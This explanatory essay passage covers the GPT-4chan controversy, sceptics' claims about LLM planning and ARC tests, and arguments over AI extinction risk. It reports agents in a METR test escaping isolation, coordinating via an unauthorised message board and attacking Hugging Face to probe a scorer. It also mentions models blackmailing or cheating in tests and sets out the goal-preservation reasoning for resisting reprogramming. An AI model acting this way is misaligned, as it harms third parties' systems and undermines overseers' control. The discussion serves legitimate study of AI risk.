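One model's record is even weaker evidence about whether people should release such models freely. If one release in five led to serious misuse, most people would call free release a bad policy, yet any single release would have an 80% chance of turning out fine. Ten in a row would turn out fine about 11% of the time, and it would take 14 for the chance of an unbroken run to fall below 5%. Whoever releases a model also has to decide before any of this evidence exists, and can't take the model back if the decision was wrong.

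But the critics' policy has a poor record too. Kurenkov, who favours restrictions, acknowledges that GPT-2 wasn't ultimately used to cause harm. Restrictions also deny researchers access to models they could have studied. People who want restrictions should be willing to say what evidence would persuade them that one was unnecessary.

### What people have done with the model since

Hugging Face eventually made its block on GPT-4chan indefinite. The company explained in *Conditions for availability*, a discussion Kilcher had started on the model's page, that it could find no licence or access system that would ensure people used the model only for research. Someone writing for a private company, Cynthia Systems, later announced there that the firm would back up controversial models and was exploring the use of models like GPT-4chan to detect hate speech, but gave no results.

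The many imitations that some critics feared don't seem to have appeared either. *GPT4chan Series Release*, a post announcing two newer models trained on 4chan boards other than /pol/, says that for a long time after the original there were no "serious fine-tunes" on 4chan data. This is only a rough indication, because people who build such models privately don't announce them.

There is better evidence that 4chan text can be useful in research. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Kenneth Li, Yida Chen, Fernanda Viégas and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on ordinary web text mixed with different amounts of 4chan. Models trained on more 4chan were more toxic by default, but they also had a more distinct internal representation of toxicity. This made toxicity easier to remove by adjusting the models' internal activity as they generated text. After the adjustment,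 models trained on a moderate amount of 4chan, around a tenth of the mix, produced less toxic text than models trained only on the cleaner data, and kept most of their general ability.

This supports Hugging Face's original hope that studying such data might help people remove its effects. It does little to support Kilcher's case, because his critics had mostly accepted that researchers could train models on toxic text. Li's team posted nothing on a forum and didn't need GPT-4chan.

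### Curiosity or provocation?

Several critics thought Kilcher had done it all to annoy people. Kurenkov found some support for this in messages on Kilcher's public chat server, which suggested that Kilcher had to some extent expected AI ethics researchers to react badly. There was no written discussion of possible harms there, though Kurenkov says people may have discussed them in voice chats.

But Kilcher was trying to do more than annoy people, as his abandoned paper shows. According to Analytics India Magazine's *Is GPT-4chan the worst AI ever?*, he said he got the idea from Elon Musk's claim that bots made up far more of Twitter than the company's official figure of 5%. Kurenkov seems right to conclude that Kilcher was partly curious, and that he either wanted to provoke people or knew he would.

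The Rickroll joke made a reasonable request easier to dismiss. In *Conditions for availability*, Kilcher politely offered to accept warnings, registration or any other condition Hugging Face wanted. He asked only that the rules not prohibit every experiment involving people, since some could be worthwhile. Another participant replied that after the tweet it was hard to believe he was acting in good faith. Hugging Face didn't give the tweet as a reason for its decision.

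### The statement of June 2022

On 21 June 2022, Stanford professors Percy Liang and Rob Reich published a statement condemning the deployment of GPT-4chan. They wrote that the AI community had no agreed norms for releasing language models but should still condemn clearly irresponsible practices. They accepted that there could be good reasons to train a model on toxic speech, such as learning to detect it. They objected to Kilcher posting 30,000 hateful messages without disclosing that a bot wrote them.

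By 5 July the statement had 360 signatures, many from people at leading universities and companies. Yoshua Bengio signed it, and Kurenkov, whose article is the fullest account of the affair, did too. Another signer was Daniel Kokotajlo, who was then at OpenAI and later became well known for his warnings about AI catastrophe. Some of Kilcher's critics therefore worry about extinction, but the complaint they signed was about hate speech and deception.

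Dustin Tran, a research scientist at Google Brain, opposed the unrestricted deployment of GPT-4chan but also opposed the statement. He told his followers that a condemnation letter against one independent researcher "smells of unnecessary pitchfork behaviour", and that there must be more civil and practical approaches. He had a point, because hundreds of established researchers had denounced one man by name without proposing a rule for the next person to follow. They also said little about the harder question of whether he should have released the model.

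Vee doubted that an "AI community" existed to set such norms. Most of the signatories belonged to established institutions, but thousands or perhaps millions of unaffiliated enthusiasts could now use the same free tools. She also asked how responsible the people who supplied the data, models and hosting were. Their work had many other uses, so Kilcher was still mainly responsible for the posting. But she was right that a public letter can only influence people who care what its signatories think. Earlier that month, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs had issued best practices for deploying language models, but these were no stronger than the letter, since Brookings noted that they were neither binding nor widely adopted.

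The clearest documented harm in the affair came from people on Twitter, who sent Oakden-Rayner transphobic and other hateful messages after her exchange with Kilcher. On 9 June she described the messages as a consequence of speaking out. She said he had chosen to "kick the hornets nest". Kurenkov reports that some of Kilcher's followers already held extremely negative views of AI ethics researchers, so some hostility was foreseeable. There is no sign that Kilcher encouraged the abuse, and he condemned it.

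## Have the sceptics been right about what language models cannot do?

Kilcher said in 2023 that he had "no idea" whether current methods would reach human intelligence. Several guests on Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) have been more confident that these methods won't. If those guests are right, the case for AI doom fails at its first step, at least for the kind of AI companies are now building.

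These guests often described the models of their day accurately. They were much worse at predicting what later models would be unable to do, and one of their best-supported claims was in doubt within two months. They still have a good case about reliability, and no test score could refute some of their arguments.

### Kambhampati's stacked blocks

In July 2024, Machine Learning Street Talk interviewed Subbarao Kambhampati, a professor of computer science at Arizona State University, in an episode titled *LLMs don't reason, they memorize*. In the abstract of a talk from the same year, *Can LLMs Reason and Plan?*, he attributed the models' answers to "approximate retrieval" and called the models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model is an old kind of text predictor that guesses the next word by counting which words have usually followed the last few. He meant that a language model produces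 something close to text in its training data rather than working out the answer.

He also argued that a system that was really working problems out would need longer for the hard ones. A language model spends the same time on each token (a word or piece of a word) however hard the question is. Kambhampati wrote in slides hosted by ICML, a machine learning conference, that the models guess just as fast when a question is undecidable, meaning that no procedure can answer every case of it.

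Retrieval and reasoning are difficult to tell apart from the answer alone. Job interviewers have long asked why manhole covers are round. One candidate may work out that a round cover can't fall through its hole and another may remember reading it, but the interviewer hears the same answer from both.

Kambhampati's team built PlanBench, a test meant to separate the two. Its best-known problems are about stacking blocks. The model is given the blocks' starting arrangement and the one it has to reach. It may move one block at a time, and only a block with nothing on top of it. It writes a list of moves, and a program checks whether they work. The standard set has 600 problems with three to five blocks, and none needs more than 16 moves.

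The team then disguised the same problems in a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which replaces the names of the actions and conditions with unrelated words. Picking up a block becomes "attack", for example. The rules connecting the words stay the same, so anyone who follows them can solve the disguised problem in the same number of moves, and a conventional planning program gets the same score on both versions. But people have written a great deal about stacking blocks and almost nothing that uses "attack" in this sense, so a model that depends on similar text should do much worse on the disguised version.

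People also reason better about familiar things than about arbitrary symbols, so a somewhat lower score on the disguised version wouldn't show that a model can't reason. A score near zero is stronger evidence, and ordinary language models scored that low. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that the best of them, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the undisguised problems, but that none reached 5% on the disguised ones. Even when the team gave GPT-4 a key for translating the strange words back into blocks, it solved only 10%.

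So in July 2024 Kambhampati had good evidence for what he told Scarfe. In September OpenAI released o1-preview, a "reasoning model" that writes long private notes before it answers. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The disguise had been public since 2022, and the team worried that it might have leaked into the training data, so they made a new one out of random strings. The model solved 37.3% of those problems, on which earlier models had scored zero.

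Kambhampati's team changed their minds quickly and honestly, publishing these results within about a week of o1's release and writing that it seemed to be an "approximate reasoner", whereas its predecessors had been approximate retrievers. They also classed o1 as a new kind of system, a "large reasoning model", so their old claim about language models could technically stand. But that makes the claim much less interesting, because a reasoning model is still a language model with further training, and it still writes one token after another. Anyone who had heard the interview and concluded that AI planning was far off would have been wrong by the autumn. The argument from speed also failed, because a model that can write a longer working can spend more time on a harder problem.

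### Planning since the reasoning models

o1-preview was far from a complete planner. Valmeekam and colleagues tried it on 110 larger problems, with six to 20 blocks and at least 20 moves, and it solved only 23.63%. A much harder test came later. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new problems of eight types, taken from an international competition for planning programs. Some were about stacking blocks, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps, and others were about delivering goods or pushing crates around a warehouse. They also made disguised versions, with random strings for every name. A separate program checked each plan.

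| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu won one of the competition's main tracks in 2023. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it on the ordinary problems and almost matched it on the disguised ones.

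A defender of Kambhampati could reply that the disguise no longer works. Gemini's written working shows that it often recognised a familiar puzzle from its structure, even with every name scrambled. It did this consistently for four of the eight types of problem and never for the other four. If recognition explained its success, scrambling the names should have reduced the number of problems it solved much more on the types it didn't recognise. But the number fell by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 on the types it recognised and from 141 to 134 on the others. Looking up a known puzzle is therefore a poor description of how it solved the second group.

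*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, by Gary Marcus in Communications of the ACM, takes up another of Kambhampati's arguments, that the text a reasoning model writes out may look like a chain of thought without being the real cause of its answer. That may well be true, and it matters to anyone who hopes to supervise a model by reading its working, but a model's plan can be correct even if the written reasoning didn't produce it.

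Kambhampati's other main claim, that language models can't guarantee their answers, has held up much better. Corrêa and colleagues had to check every plan with outside software because the models sometimes write invalid ones. The models also use far more computing power than conventional planners, which solve many of these problems in seconds on a single processor. The models' performance is also uneven. All three conventional planners in the comparison solved all 45 problems about running a lift, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 36.

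Models have had particular trouble recognising when a goal is impossible. When Valmeekam and colleagues gave o1-preview 100 block problems with impossible goals, it recognised 27 of them and wrote full, necessarily wrong plans for 54. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness when they tested 11 openly available models on 1,040 planning questions. Larger models and longer reasoning gave better answers about the next step, such as whether an action is allowed now and what it would change, but hardly better ones about whether a goal could be reached at all or which conditions every successful plan must meet at some point.

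The statistical model that best fitted these answers multiplies two chances, one for each ability. If a language model has a 90% chance of getting the step-by-step part of a question right and a 20% chance on the reachability part, it answers correctly 18% of the time. Perfecting the first ability would raise that only to 20%. This would explain how a language model can improve a lot and still fail at a certain kind of question. But the largest models Huang and colleagues tested have 27 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial systems are thought to have, so those systems may not have the same weakness.

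Kambhampati's remedy is to let a language model propose plans and have a separate program check them. His team had already reached 82% on some of the block problems this way, using models that did badly alone. This is good engineering advice, but it also makes the models' unreliability less reassuring. A system that succeeds only 30% of the time, but can check its results and try again, has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Unreliability protects better when the first failure ends the plan, as when an intruder sets off an alarm.

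Liron Shapira, who hosts the YouTube show Doom Debates, recorded a three-hour reply to the interview, *Liron Reacts to Subbarao Kambhampati on Machine Learning Street Talk* (Shapira, 2024). He questions the comparison with n-gram models, goes through the manhole-cover example, and ends with nearly 40 minutes on block stacking, PlanBench and what future models will do. He published it on 28 November 2024, two months after the o1 scores became public, so he had evidence that Kambhampati had lacked in July. The argument over the word "reasoning" matters less to Shapira's side, because a plan that works can be dangerous whatever we call the process that produced it.

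### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, a former Google engineer, has a deeper objection to test scores in general. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task isn't the same as intelligence, because enough practice or built-in knowledge can produce skill at almost anything. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills. By that measure, if two systems start with similar knowledge and end up playing a game equally well, one that needed ten games to learn it is more intelligent than one that needed ten million.

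The idea has been important on Machine Learning Street Talk. The channel's notes for the Kambhampati interview cite Chollet's paper and list an 11-minute discussion of his test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC).

Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the first grid contains several shapes of different sizes, and the second contains only the largest, now in the colour of the smallest. Three such pairs are enough for most people to work out the rule. The puzzles need only simple ideas, such as size, number and being inside something. Each puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answers to old ones should be little help.

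Chollet wrote in 2019 that no existing machine learning method seemed able to tackle ARC. He was right, and remained so for several years. But by July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, had verified that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the original version. The foundation had meanwhile introduced ARC-AGI-2, with harder puzzles of the same type. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on it in May 2025, and in September 2026 OpenAI itself reported a score of 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

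ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player must work out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all of the games. The best model at launch scored 0.50%, according to the foundation's revised scoring in April. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard conditions the foundation uses to compare companies' models.

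The sceptical view, if read as a forecast that this line of research would stall on ARC, has been wrong three times, and sooner each time. Models took years to do well on the original test. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% to 95% in 16 months, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost nothing to well over half in six months.

But Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence still holds, and the same scores give it some support. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model that beat the planning programs, scored 98% on the original ARC but only 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 when that test came out. A person who found the original's grid puzzles that easy would not have been helpless at ARC-AGI-3's games. The model seems to have learned one skill and then needed to learn the next separately. Newer models' success on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show how efficiently they learn, because a company that knows the format can train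 a model on any number of similar puzzles, and outsiders can't see how much of this it has done.

Language models' poor early results on each new kind of test deserve serious attention from anyone asking whether the models learn like people. But if models then master each test within a year or so, those early results offer little comfort to someone worried about what AI will be able to do in two years.

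The ARC-AGI-3 results also depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model that passes it information and manages its memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test, while the foundation said it wasn't claiming that Astra is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people in all areas.

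This supports the sceptics' view that a headline score can overstate a model's ability, but it doesn't make the whole system less capable. Companies deploy models with harnesses, and if better software can add 37 points, a test without that software may underestimate what users can get from the model.

Scarfe has partly changed his own view. In 2026 he told the programmer Jeremy Howard that he would now call models intelligent "in restricted domains", and gave ARC as the reason. He added that intelligence is of little use to a system that lacks the knowledge to direct it well.

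### Howard on coding

Howard, who founded the teaching and research group fast.ai, is unusually well placed to judge language models because he helped invent the way companies train them. In 2018 he took a model trained to predict Wikipedia text and fine-tuned it to classify film reviews, and it beat specialised systems that had taken other researchers years. He expected this to work because predicting the next word well requires some grasp of what the text is about, so he has never thought that the models merely memorise.

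In Machine Learning Street Talk's *Vibe Coding is a Slot Machine* (2026), Howard argues that language models interpolate. A smooth curve drawn through dots on a graph is a good guide to where a new dot would fall between them, but beyond the last dot it may go in any direction. Howard thinks language models do something similar in many more dimensions. In his view, they combine things from their training data, sometimes brilliantly, but become "worse than stupid" when a task takes them outside it.

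In the transcript, *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, Howard's best example is a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a computer can run. Anthropic had its model Claude write one in the programming language Rust, without access to existing compiler code. Howard says Claude's compiler repeats a design choice from LLVM, a widely used compiler system. According to him, LLVM's creator, Chris Lattner, now considers that choice a mistake, and nobody else had made it. This is hard to explain unless Claude was reproducing what it had learned from LLVM.

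The general claim about interpolation, however, is hard to test. Howard admits that the training data is so large, with so many ways to combine its parts, that "we don't really know yet" where the limits are. If the only sign that a task lies outside the data is that the model fails at it, the claim can never be proved wrong. To test it, someone has to name such a task in advance. The planning problems with random names and the ARC-AGI-3 games were reasonable attempts at this, and on both, models went from complete or nearly complete failure to solving most of the test.

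The difficulty is clearer in mathematics. Howard said mathematicians had told him that AI's solutions to some open problems were "not sparks of insight" but combinations of closely related work. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer could check. Some of the unchecked results may contain errors, but even if all are correct, a determined sceptic can call them recombinations, since most human mathematics also builds on closely related work.

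Howard's claim about programming is more useful because he specifies which part of the job will change. He says models are good at coding, which he defines as turning a clear description of a program into working code, but bad at software engineering, which means deciding what the pieces should be and how they should fit together. A model now types perhaps 90% of his code, but this hasn't made him much more productive because typing "was never the slow bit". He thinks it is "possibly always gonna be true" that models are bad at engineering.

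He said that his company had found only a "tiny uptick" in the software people actually release when it studied the matter. Later evidence partly supports this. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) describes research in which Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Thirty per cent is more than a tiny uptick, but the gap between the two figures fits Howard's distinction. The gap doesn't prove that models lack engineering skill, because testing, approval and finding customers would slow releases even if the models were excellent engineers.

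His own experience is a complication too. A 5,000-line program that his products relied on began to crash after an update, and he couldn't work out why. After about two weeks of alternating between two OpenAI models, he had a version that worked, and as far as he knows it is the only one that does. But he still didn't understand the code and didn't know whether to risk his company's product on it. His example shows a model doing more than typing, since he couldn't easily have done the work himself, but it also shows a real drawback of depending on a model.

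The word "always" has much less support. Howard said there was no theoretical reason to believe a language model would ever be able to do original engineering, and no data suggesting it. But a lack of reasons to expect something isn't a reason to rule it out. Kambhampati had made a very similar remark in his 2024 slides, that there was "little a priori reason" to believe language models could plan. In the same interview, Howard compared believers in AI doom to a cult that can always explain away its failures unless it names a date, but his own "possibly always" doesn't have a date either.

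### The book that says "never"

The most sweeping argument came to MLST through Walid Saba, who had reviewed *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2022). In the book, Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, argue that AI equal to human intelligence is mathematically impossible. They say human intelligence is a capability of the brain and nervous system, which form a complex dynamic system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would run on a computer. In University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith says that getting past these barriers would take a mathematical revolution greater than the invention of calculus.

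Saba (2022), reviewing the book in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, called it "perhaps the strongest argument ever made against strong AI". Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* is by a reader who looked for the best technical book against imminent AI doom and chose this one.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion depends on a third, that a machine can match human intelligence only by modelling the system that produces it. Engineers have often matched a natural ability by other means. An aeroplane isn't a working model of a bird, and a chess program doesn't simulate a grandmaster's brain. The case for AI doom also doesn't depend on a machine copying the human mind.

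Rapaport (2023) makes a related objection in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* He thinks Landgrebe and Smith show at most that the task is impossible in practice with current mathematics, not that it is logically impossible or that no other kind of theory could succeed. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's notes, Saba similarly accepted the argument about present mathematics when he spoke on the show, but questioned the word "never" and hoped for new mathematics.

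Saba had also changed his mind about language models since his remark about memorising infinity. When he discussed the book, he called them an existence proof that a machine can learn much of language from text alone. He thought a thousand of the best engineers, including founders of the field such as Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, couldn't have built anything as competent by writing rules. He still found the models brittle and thought they needed too much data. The notes list a chapter on his "change of heart", which also covers sceptics like Gary Marcus.

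No test score can settle the book's claim, because its supporters can always say that a result falls short of full human intelligence. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, says the second edition has the same core argument as the first. *Barry Smith on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) dates the second edition to 2025. Reasoning models were already solving disguised planning problems by then. The press release for the first edition did include one claim with a date. Elon Musk had said in 2020 that AI would surpass human intelligence within five years, and the release replied "not by 2025, not ever". The sceptics were right about the first part, since AI in 2025 was still well short of people at many kinds of work. People who warn about AI should also have to acknowledge the dates they got wrong.

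### A sceptic with a high P(doom)?

Keith Duggar, who took part in the Saba episode, agreed that the models of the time were too brittle and that much work remained on what he called the "other 5%" of accuracy. Yet when he debated Shapira in October 2024, Doom Debates (2024) listed the episode as "Dr. Keith Duggar has a high P(doom)?! Debate with MLST Co-host".

The title is weak evidence of exactly what Duggar believes, because it doesn't include a number and hosts choose titles to attract viewers. Shapira, who puts his own P(doom) at around 50% in *Robin Hanson and Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, is also not a neutral judge of what counts as high. But critics of language models can have a high P(doom) without contradicting themselves, since other methods might still produce very capable AI.

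Suppose a sceptic gives language models only a 20% chance of ever leading to AI that outdoes people at most work. If they fail, she thinks there is a 60% chance that researchers will get there by some other method. Her total for the capability claim is

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.68, or 68%.

If she gives even chances to each of the other three steps in the case for AI doom, her P(doom) is 0.68 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 8.5%. The person in the earlier example, who put the capability claim at 80%, got 10%. (Both sets of numbers are invented.) The two could disagree about whether language models reason and still reach almost the same estimate of the danger. They would probably disagree more about when doom might happen, and an extra 20 years to prepare could help a great deal.

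A person who bases a very low P(doom) on capability scepticism alone has to be confident that no method will work. Landgrebe and Smith claim this, though Saba wouldn't quite accept it. Kambhampati's planning tests and Howard's experience with code can't support such a broad claim because both are about existing systems.

When Scarfe asked Howard about existential risk, Howard said he hadn't wanted to rely on the argument that AI won't be very powerful, because "we're all just guessing". He assumes that AI might become incredibly powerful, and his case against the warnings is about who would control it.

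## Do the sceptics' other arguments answer the case for extinction risk?

Howard's argument about control is one of four made on Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) that could hold even if AI became extremely capable. The others are that nobody has explained how AI would kill everyone, that P(doom) figures are guesswork, and that other dangers deserve more worry.

These are good reasons to distrust confident forecasts of extinction and some of the laws people have proposed to prevent it, but none shows that the risk is small. Howard's argument may even suggest the risk is larger, because he expects something close to a catastrophe if the wrong people get control of a very powerful AI.

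### How would AI kill everyone?

In June 2023, Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued in the Munk Debates, a Canadian series of public debates, that AI poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against them. Scarfe later went through the arguments on his show with David Foster, who wrote a textbook on generative AI.

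Tegmark said AI had an unparalleled "blast radius". According to Machine Learning Street Talk's description of the episode, Scarfe and Foster replied that he gave no credible mechanism by which it could lead to extinction. They argued that such an extreme claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that Tegmark offered only speculation about future technology, which can't justify restrictions on research. They also criticised LeCun for being vague about why superintelligence won't arrive soon, but strongly agreed with Mitchell.

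People who fear AI doom usually answer with an analogy to chess. A beginner who plays a grandmaster can be almost certain of losing without knowing which piece will trap her king, because she would have to be as good as he is to predict his moves.

The beginner can be so confident because she knows that her opponent is much stronger, that he is trying to beat her, and that skill decides chess games. But skill doesn't always decide the result. The grandmaster couldn't beat a careful child at noughts and crosses, and he would probably lose even at chess if he gave a decent club player his queen and both rooks. In the argument over AI, people disagree about whether AI will be much stronger than us, whether it will work against us, and whether intelligence could overcome humanity's head start in weapons, factories and numbers.

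So the chess answer is fair to someone who accepts the claims about capability, goals and power and still wants to know the exact moves, but it doesn't support those claims. Tegmark didn't need to tell Scarfe and Foster exactly how extinction would happen. He needed to give them reasons to think that greater ability would be decisive in the world, as it is in chess, unlike in noughts and crosses, where any competent player can force a draw.

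Scarfe and Foster asked for the wrong kind of evidence, though. They concluded that nobody had made a credible case that "today's AI" is an existential threat, but the warnings are mostly about later systems. They also accepted that machines will surpass human intelligence, leaving only how and when in question. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal explains why present data can't settle the risk from those later systems. Extrapolating from the few deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that estimate would apply only to current technology.

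### Robert Miles and the missing survival instinct

Scarfe and Foster also said that Bengio had no evidence that machines would develop a desire for self-preservation. MLST had already discussed the usual answer a month before the Munk Debate, when Scarfe and Duggar talked to Robert Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety. The episode, Machine Learning Street Talk's *ROBERT MILES* (2023), includes a section on the orthogonality thesis and goal preservation.

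The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If it is true, making a system cleverer won't by itself make it kinder. Goal preservation is the idea that a system pursuing a goal has a reason to stop people changing that goal. For example, a program programmed to maximise a company's profits will usually make less profit if someone reprograms it to plant trees, so it could resist reprogramming even without any desire to live.

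This answers the objection that machines have no survival instinct, but it doesn't show whether real systems behave this way. There is now some evidence on that. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July, apparently to find out how the test's scorer worked. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they coordinated through an unauthorised message board. AI systems can therefore help one another break into other people's computers, even in pursuit of a fairly mundane goal. The attack doesn't show that such agents could overpower people who were trying to stop them, or that they would pursue anything on the scale of extinction.

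### Could anything count against AI doom?

The chess answer becomes an excuse if its supporters can explain away every observation. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that this has already happened. They founded the AI company Mechanize, and they begin by noting that their critics think its work will destroy the world, so they have an obvious interest in the outcome of the debate.

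Their target is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that current training methods will produce AI systems with strange goals that nobody intended. It compares training to evolution, which favoured people who had children but produced people who love ice cream.

In the essay, Barnett and colleagues argue that a theory about current training methods should predict something about current models. But Yudkowsky and Soares treat a chatbot's friendliness as very weak evidence that its goals are friendly, because its makers trained it to sound that way. They count blackmail in a test or cheating on a programming task as evidence for their view. Barnett and colleagues conclude that nothing a current model does could prove the theory wrong.

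Part of this complaint is plainly right. If an observation would raise your confidence in a theory, then looking for it and not finding it has to lower your confidence. Suppose someone gives the theory of strange goals a 50% chance. She thinks a round of tests would catch a model attempting blackmail 80% of the time if the theory is true, and 40% of the time if it is false. If the tests catch one, her estimate should rise to

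(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 67%.

If the tests find nothing, her estimate should fall to 25%. She can't raise it when they find blackmail but refuse to lower it when they don't. She can say that clean tests are weak evidence, but then blackmail must be fairly weak evidence too, unless a well-behaved model would almost never do it.

Barnett and colleagues are less convincing when they compare suspicion of a friendly AI to suspicion of a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office. They say it is implausible, without specific evidence, that the colleague is trying to poison everyone. But that is because we have long experience of colleagues and hardly any of them are poisoners. We have no such experience of machines more capable than people. Developers also spend months rewarding an AI for seeming friendly, which nobody has done with the colleague.

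Their own theory has the same weakness they find in the book. They call the models' bad behaviour "distinctly human", since people also blackmail, cheat and hate, and say this supports a theory of human drives over one of alien drives. But people have done almost every harmful thing a language model could do in a test, so it is hard to imagine misbehaviour that wouldn't fit the theory. One reader of the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum also pointed out that AI wouldn't need alien goals to be dangerous. A single human with superhuman intelligence might be a disaster too, because that person would want things that other people don't.

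### Will there be time to learn from mistakes?

The best part of the essay is about correction. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers will get only one try, because they can test their methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the methods must then work on a system that could. Barnett and colleagues reply that there is a wide range between those two conditions. They say Microsoft would be difficult to shut down but can't take over the world, and that AI systems will pass through a similar stage, when they can resist control in some circumstances but people can still observe and fix the problems. They add that OpenAI used this process to make its models much more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

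How much warning people get depends on how suddenly new abilities appear. Miles's episode had a section on this too, and its notes cite a 2023 paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, in which Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many apparent jumps in ability come from the way researchers score models. For example, if a task has ten steps that must all go right, a model that improves from 80% to 95% on each step raises its chance of finishing the task from about 11% to 60%. Measuring only finished tasks would make steady progress on the steps look like a leap.

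This helps the sceptics, because steady progress is easier to monitor. But breaking into a computer network also takes many steps, and the victims care about whether the whole attack succeeds. They would have less warning than the steady improvement suggests, unless someone was measuring progress on the individual steps.

Trial and error also works only if people can see the errors, and they would see none from a system that hid its aims until it could win. But only a system very good at deception could hide its aims perfectly, and earlier, less skilled systems would probably get caught trying, which is a reason to expect at least some warning.

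People who fear AI doom could make their view much easier to test by saying what they expect from these intermediate systems. They might predict that agents will seek unauthorised access more often as they become more capable, even though companies train them not to. If the rate fell over several generations of models, they should lower their P(doom). The attack on Hugging Face is the kind of event they would have predicted. It is also the kind of mistake that Barnett and colleagues expect people to learn from, so the behaviour of later models will be more informative than the attack itself.

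### Are P(doom) figures good enough for policy?

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, makes a narrower argument. He says that nobody knows how likely AI doom is and that governments shouldn't act as if somebody did, but he doesn't claim that it is unlikely. He made this argument in *Sayash Kapoor*, a Machine Learning Street Talk interview from the 2024 ICML conference, and in an essay with his colleague Arvind Narayanan.

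*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) argues that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a risk owes them an explanation. If that explanation is a probability, someone has to be able to justify it. An insurer can justify the price of a car policy with records of past accidents, but AI has never caused human extinction, and no past event is similar enough to use instead. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike, although none has happened in recorded history, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. No comparable theory describes how AI will develop or whether people will lose control of it.

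That leaves personal judgements, which vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure too close to zero to see on the tournament's graph.

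It may seem not to matter much whether a small risk is 0.1% or 10%, but it can reverse a decision. Suppose a government is considering a law that would delay the most powerful AI systems by several years. The delay would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, but it would cost five million lives because new medicines would arrive later. (I.e. these are invented numbers, and the sum counts only people now alive.) With eight billion people in the world, the expected number of lives saved is

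8 billion × 0.1 × P(doom).

The law leads to five million deaths, so the government should pass it only if it saves more lives than that on average. It saves 80 million if P(doom) is 10% but only 800,000 if P(doom) is 0.1%, and the break-even point is about 0.6%. The median AI expert in the tournament would therefore support the law, and the median superforecaster would oppose it.

But a government that rejects the law is also making a bet, even if it declines to give a probability. It is acting as if P(doom) were below 0.6%, or as if the delay would reduce the risk by less than a tenth.

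Kapoor and Narayanan make such a bet themselves. They say that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). In a comment on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could know that if nobody can estimate the risk. He said the uncertainty applied to both sides, and he wasn't sure that either restricting or not restricting AI was the right response.

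They defend themselves by saying that the two sides have different burdens of proof. In a liberal democracy, they argue, the state shouldn't limit people's freedom based on beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their numbers. The principle is respectable, but it treats the absence of a law as neutral. If AI companies are putting everyone at risk, they are doing so without everyone's permission, and reasonable people can reject the companies' belief that the risk is worth taking.

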